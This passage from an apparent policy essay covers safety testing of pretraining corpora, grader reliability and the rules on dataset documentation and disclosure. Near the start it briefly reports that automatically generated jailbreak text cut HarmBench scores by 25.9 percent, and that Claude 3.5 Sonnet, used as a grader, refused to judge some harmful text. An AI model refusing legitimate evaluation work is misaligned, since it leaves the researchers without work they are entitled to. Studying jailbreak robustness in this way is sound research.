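A more serious worry is that people will conclude from a good score that a corpus is safe. Kaiyom and colleagues warn that HELM Safety can't show that a model is safe, because it leaves out many risks and covers others thinly. When they added automatically generated jailbreak text to HarmBench's requests, the scores of nine models fell by an average of 25.9 percent.

Results from a proxy model are even less representative of the product people will use. Chang and colleagues found that two models pretrained on the same corpus with different seeds failed on noticeably different prompts. Their failure rates across prompts had a correlation of 0.811, only slightly higher than the 0.779 for models trained on different corpora. Two post-trained copies of one pretrained model had a correlation of 0.984. The same jailbreak template was the most effective against both models in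 only 27 percent of pairs trained on the same corpus.

A list of jailbreaks that failed on a proxy model is weak evidence about the large model trained later on the same data. The proxy's overall failure rate is more informative because it depends more on the corpus. To avoid false assurance, the suite should report differences between corpora and not use labels such as "safe" or "passed". Developers would still have to test the finished model in full, but they would have even less to go on without the suite's results.

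### Graders that change or close

A standard suite depends on its grader, which may be withdrawn. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered the toxicity classifier Perspective API free since 2017, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61 papers used Perspective to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter pretraining data. Jigsaw sometimes retrained Perspective without publicly recording the versions. When other researchers rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49 percent. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on HELM's toxicity benchmark. A team comparing this year's corpus with last year's could have mistaken the effect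 of retraining Perspective for an improvement in the data.

The Perspective classifier tends to mark African American English as toxic. If a team uses Perspective both to filter a corpus and to grade the resulting model, the model may score well partly because the filter removed text in that dialect and the model no longer writes in it. The filtering experiments by Longpre and colleagues have this weakness.

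Hartmann and colleagues recommend classifiers with published parameters and clear version numbers, and human labels where possible. SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, comes with such a classifier, a 7B model fine-tuned on 2,640 labelled examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that the classifier's agreement with human labels has a Cohen's kappa of 81 percent, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. To manage changes to the tests themselves, EleutherAI requires contributors to its harness to give a task a new version number whenever they change it in a way that affects results.

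A grader with published parameters stays available but can still be inaccurate. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's data and can mark any profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's intent. WildGuard, also open, missed many refusals in the jailbreak study. Commercial judges have faults too. When Kaiyom and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade one model's answers to HarmBench, it graded only 72.8 percent, mostly because it refused to judge harmful text.

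Teams can limit the damage by saving every answer along with the grader's name and version, so that others can regrade old models when a better classifier appears. Three thousand answers take only a few megabytes. But some of them may contain dangerous instructions, and Chang and colleagues released their judge's labels without the answers. A benchmark's organisers could keep the answers private and rescore them on request, but this would require an institution willing to maintain the archive for years.

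## Proposals to require safety reporting with dataset releases

A standard suite does little good if teams don't run it or if they withhold bad results. Conferences, hosting platforms and governments could therefore require publishers to report safety results whenever they release a corpus. None of the main rules on training data requires this yet. They mostly cover what a corpus contains and, less fully, how its makers filtered it.

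A publisher releasing Dolma without Reddit could describe the contents by listing the remaining sources, and describe the filtering by explaining why it removed the Reddit text. To report a safety outcome, it would have to train models on the versions with and without Reddit, then test them.

### What a datasheet covers

Many publishers document a corpus with a datasheet, which answers a list of questions from *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021). The questions cover the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and suitable uses. One prompts the publisher to warn users about anything in the data that could lead to unfair treatment of a group.

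Li and colleagues filled in a datasheet for DCLM. They answered the questions about offensive and sensitive content in prose, and hoped that others would build "improved safety filters". The team had toxicity and bias results for its final model, but the datasheet did not require any measured outcomes.

A prose warning has some value, since a company making a children's tutor learns from it to expect abusive text. But the same warning applies to almost any corpus taken from the web, so it can't help the company choose between C4 and DCLM-Baseline.

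### The rules in force

The table shows the four rules most likely to affect a pretraining corpus, as they stood in late November 2026.

| Rule | Who must comply | Covers a publisher of data alone? | What they report | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026, Evaluations and Datasets Track | Authors who submit a dataset | Yes | Basic facts about the files and eight "responsible AI" fields | Possible rejection of the paper |
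| Hugging Face dataset card | Nobody, since the template is a suggestion | Yes, if it chooses to fill one in | Contents, creation, biases and limitations | None for an empty card |
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market | No | A summary of the training content and some processing steps | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
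| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians | No | Twelve topics, including cleaning and processing | None in the law itself |

The NeurIPS rule is the most promising of these for open corpora. DCLM and FineWeb both appeared at the conference in 2024, in the predecessor of its Evaluations and Datasets Track, so a safety requirement there would have reached two of the best-known data projects. Authors must supply a Croissant file, a machine-readable description of the dataset. Until this year, its compulsory fields covered details such as the name, licence, location and structure of the files. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) added compulsory fields on responsible use, and reviewers will see a flag on any dataset that lacks them.

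Those fields cover limitations, biases, personal information, use cases, social impact, synthetic data, source datasets, and how the authors collected, filtered and labelled the data. Under the NeurIPS hosting guidelines, failure to fill them in may be grounds for rejection.

Some of the questions come close to covering safety outcomes. Authors must discuss how biases in the data may affect a model's behaviour, but they can answer with a prediction. They must also list the uses for which they have evidence that the data works and those for which they have none. The instructions in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor* go further for synthetic data, where authors should give evidence that models trained on it perform about as well as models trained on real data. This evidence comes from trained models, but it concerns their performance rather than their safety.

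Hugging Face, which hosts many open corpora, has a template for dataset cards, the documentation pages attached to datasets. The 2023 version, described in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), has a section on considerations for using the data, with headings for social impact, biases and other limitations. A safety score could go under another heading, for supported tasks and leaderboards. Publishers did not have to fill in the template, though. Only 31 percent of the 24,065 dataset repositories on the platform in March 2023 had a card with any text in it.

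The European rule has the heaviest penalty but does not apply to someone who only publishes data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers providers of general-purpose models, including free and open-source ones. A research group could come under the rule if it also released a large model. Separate Commission guidelines treat more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations of training as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The final DCLM model took about

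$$6ND=6\times6.9\text{ billion}\times2.6\text{ trillion}\approx1.1\times10^{23}$$

operations, which is just over the line, while DCLM's 1B-scale run took about 400 times less than the limit. Even the larger model might escape, because the Act excludes models that researchers develop solely for science.

Providers must list their main datasets and describe the other sources. For scraped text, they name the domains that make up the top 10 percent by amount of content. Small companies name the top 5 percent or the top 1,000 domains. Providers report the total amount of text, images or other material only as one of three very broad ranges, and they don't have to give the exact mixture. They must explain how they removed illegal content, but the Commission deliberately kept "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" confidential. A company can therefore keep its quality classifier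 and its toxicity threshold secret. The Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks, but these duties concern the model and don't require anyone to compare corpora.

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to publish one.

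California's law covers filtering more directly. It requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned, processed or modified their datasets, and for what purpose (text reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). A developer could probably comply with one sentence about removing harmful text. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. It has no exemption for small developers or open models, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* in the newsletter Popular AI (2026). The state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

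The AI company xAI has challenged the law on free speech grounds. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues. The judge reasoned that the disclosures help people choose between competing AI models, according to passages reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). An appeal court heard the case on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position. The court had published no decision by 28 November, and developers must comply in the meantime.

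### Why voluntary reporting may not spread

Publishers might report safety results without any rule if silence made them look bad. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose that every publisher has tested its corpus, that readers know this, and that nobody can fake a result. The publisher with the best score reports it. Readers then assume that each silent publisher has the average score of the remaining group, so those above that average gain by reporting too. This lowers the average of those still silent, which gives the next publishers a reason to report, and so on until only the publisher with the worst score has nothing to gain and readers can take silence as a sign of a bad score.

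In 1985 Ronald Dye pointed out that a silent company may simply have no information. A publisher with a bad result can then hide among those that never ran a test. To see how much this matters, suppose that safety scores range evenly from 0 to 1, and that a share $p$ of publishers have tested their corpora, whatever their true scores. A publisher with a result reports it only if it beats the score that readers would assume from silence. Call that assumed score $t$. The silent group consists of publishers without a result, whose average score is ½, and publishers hiding a score below $t$, whose average is $t/2$. Readers who judge the group correctly will therefore assume

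$$t=\frac{(1-p)\cdot\frac12+pt\cdot\frac t2}{(1-p)+pt},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t=\frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

Because scores range evenly, $t$ is also the share of tested publishers that hide their results.

| Publishers that have run a test | Tested publishers that stay silent | All publishers that report a score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 5% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% |
| 90% | 24% | 68% |
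| 99% | 9% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

Probably few teams that release open corpora test their proxy models for safety, so readers have little reason to suspect that a team that reports no score is hiding a bad one. A team with a bad score therefore loses little by not publishing it. Reporting becomes common only when almost all teams test. Reaching that point voluntarily would be hard, especially if the first publisher to report fears losing users to rivals.

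The calculation also favors voluntary reporting, because it assumes that users care about safety and notice when a score is missing. If they choose a corpus by its MMLU score, a publisher loses no users by withholding a safety score, even when every publisher has run the safety test.

### Whether documentation rules change what people do

In 2025 NeurIPS required the basic Croissant file for the first time but left the responsible-AI fields optional, which allows a rough comparison of required and optional reporting. In its review of that year, NeurIPS found that most accepted papers included the required file. Gaps in the first submissions were fairly small, with 11.9 percent lacking a licence and less than 1 percent lacking a name. But very few authors filled in the optional fields on bias, sensitive content and data collection.

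This suggests that authors do only what a conference requires. But the compulsory fields were also much easier to complete, because Hugging Face and other hosts fill them in automatically, whereas authors had to write the answers on bias themselves. The 2026 submissions will be a better test, since those answers are now compulsory.

It is less clear that compliance improves the data. In the 2025 survey, 58 percent of the authors who responded thought the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough. However, only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers responded, and 11 percent of those had not opened the datasets.

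Where documentation is voluntary, publishers describe the contents of a dataset far more fully than its risks. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset cards on Hugging Face. About two-thirds had at least a partial description of the dataset, 17 percent explained how it was created, and 9 percent covered considerations for its use.

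Yang and colleagues studied all 7,433 dataset cards that contained text. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 percent of cards had all the recommended sections, compared with 7.9 percent among datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, or large organisations may have both the staff to write it and the reputation to draw downloads. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1 percent of the text.

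Developers seem less reluctant to publish numbers than other information. In a sample of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90 percent gave evaluation metrics, while several other kinds of information appeared in fewer than half. A requirement to report one more score might therefore meet less resistance than a request for a written discussion of social impact.

Public pressure can also increase disclosure, though the gains may not last. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues began in 2023, scores leading AI developers on 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after the researchers asked companies to submit information directly, then fell to 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used different indicators and added companies, so the fall overstates any real decline. Training data remained one of the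 subjects companies disclosed least about.

Early compliance with the European rule was poor. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models. The Commission could not issue fines until August 2026, so compliance after that date is a better test of the rule.

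Companies complied sooner in California, where OpenAI and xAI have both posted disclosures. Popular AI found that both group their data into broad categories, such as public internet data and material from third parties. Readers cannot tell from such broad categories how either company filtered its corpus.

### A shared format for results

If publishers did report safety scores, readers would need to know how each team had produced them. In capability testing, the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 63.7 on MMLU with one set of evaluation code and 48.8 with another. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, June 2026) gives this example and proposes a standard record for evaluation results. The project's public collection already held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models by early May.

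Each record lists the model, the source of the result, the settings and the score. It also states whether the developer or an independent group ran the test, and whether a lower score is better. This matters for safety because 0.31 could be a good score on a toxicity test but a poor one on a coding test. Software converts results from three common evaluation packages, including EleutherAI's harness and HELM, into this format, so teams that use one of them would have little extra work.

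A record can also link to a file with every prompt and answer. When Batzner and colleagues reran some of HELM's published tests, they found that one model's official answers to a reasoning test were blank and had scored zero, while their own run produced real answers. On a toxicity test, blank answers would look perfectly safe, and someone who saw only the average score couldn't tell they were blank.

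The format was not designed as a safety report for a corpus. Such a report would also have to name the corpus version, the comparison corpus, the training recipe and the seeds. Publishers could put these in the format's space for additional details until its maintainers add fields for them.

People often leave fields blank even when there is a standard format. Averaged across the 31 kinds of source in the collection, only 27 percent of records include the platform that ran the model, and 23 percent include the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. Batzner and colleagues chose to accept incomplete records because a strict standard would have excluded most existing results. A conference that wants to compare corpora would need a stricter standard.

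### The burden on small groups

The low-compute suite would add less than 0.2 percent to the compute of a team that had already trained 20 proxy models at DCLM's 1B scale, but a library that releases digitised newspapers may have trained none. The library would need at least 26 H100 hours to train DCLM's smallest model on its data and another 26 to train one on a comparison corpus. This would cost about $208 at $4 an hour, and the library would also need someone who knows how to do the training. An archive in a minority language may not have enough text to train even that model. If such publishers had to report safety outcomes, some would probably not release their data.

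Exempting teams that use little compute would solve most of this. A conference could require safety results only from teams that used more than 1,000 H100 hours training models to choose their data. DCLM used about 1.2 million hours and FineWeb about 80,000, both far above the limit. A group could run 38 of DCLM's smallest experiments and stay below it. An eight-hour safety suite would add 0.8 percent to the compute of a team at the limit. This limit is better than one based on corpus size, because every team above a compute limit has models to test. Some teams might under-report their hours, but the model sizes and token counts in their papers would often reveal it.

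Hosting platforms could instead base the requirement on downloads. Yang and colleagues found that 82 datasets accounted for 80 percent of all downloads on Hugging Face in 2023, so a rule for the most popular datasets would affect few publishers and cover most use. However, a publisher may not learn that the rule applies until long after the release, when its staff are working on other projects and it has newer models. In such cases an independent group could run the tests, and the *Every Eval Ever* format would identify that group as the source of the results.

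### A "not tested" field

Publishers below the limit could enter "not tested", which takes no compute and prevents readers from mistaking a missing result for a good one. Batzner and colleagues similarly record an unknown setting as unknown instead of assuming a default. The NeurIPS question about uses for which authors have no evidence could serve the same purpose if it explicitly mentioned safety tests of trained models.

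The field would also weaken Dye's objection. If a team could lose its publication for a false answer, a team with a bad result could no longer pretend to have no result.

Larger teams should not be able to satisfy the rule by reporting "not tested". Matthews and Postlewaite showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) that a duty to disclose any test result can discourage sellers from testing their products. Without that duty, a dataset publisher can test privately and release only good scores. If it must publish every result, it may choose not to test. A conference that wants results from large projects therefore has to require testing as well as disclosure.

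### Box-ticking

Authors can satisfy most documentation rules with vague prose. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that recent technical reports follow the standard templates in form but describe filtering only in general terms. The developers of Google's Gemma, for example, wrote only that they had used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality text. Software such as the NeurIPS validator can check that a file is complete and that the data loads, but not whether an answer about bias is informative.

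A requirement to report a score is harder to meet with empty phrases, and it gives reviewers something to question, such as a failure rate twice that of the comparison corpus. Teams could still choose an easy test or report only their best seed, so the rule would have to name the tests and require results from every model trained on the final corpus. Releasing the models would let others check the figures, as Chang and colleagues did when they ran safety tests on the DataDecide models.

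### Publishers who stop releasing data

Requiring safety reports when a corpus is released gives developers a reason not to release it. Open research groups would bear the burden, while companies that keep their corpora secret would not have to report anything. This would hurt safety research, which depends on open corpora and models for controlled comparisons.

There is little evidence on how dataset publishers would react. Submissions to the NeurIPS track rose from 1,820 in 2024 to 1,995 in 2025, the year it made hosting and metadata compulsory, so the new rules did not drive authors away in large numbers. Growth slowed sharply, since submissions had doubled every year until 2024, but that pace could not have lasted long under any rules. Academic authors will also fill in a form to get a publication, while a company that releases a corpus mainly for goodwill might not.

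The conference could reduce the risk by first adding a field that accepts any honest answer, and later making safety tests compulsory for large projects. It has already suggested that future papers might need a section on "demonstrated impact", linking features of a dataset to evaluation results. Safety results would fit in that section beside the capability scores that authors already want to show.

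Only governments can require safety reporting from companies that keep their data closed. EU and California rules already apply to the model, so a company can't avoid them by withholding its data. Lawmakers could also require companies to report how safety results affected their choice of data. Companies would object that this exposes trade secrets. xAI argues that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what to collect.

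American law may also limit what a state can demand. On 9 November 2026 the appeal court hearing xAI's case ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. According to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the court allowed the state to require figures for a company's own emissions and the energy it buys, though one of the three judges would have blocked those too. The court found that the state probably can't require companies to report their suppliers' and customers' emissions or to predict climate risk. If courts treated AI in the same way, a state could more easily defend a rule requiring a developer to publish test results from its own models than one requiring it to predict the harm its data might cause in models that other people train.
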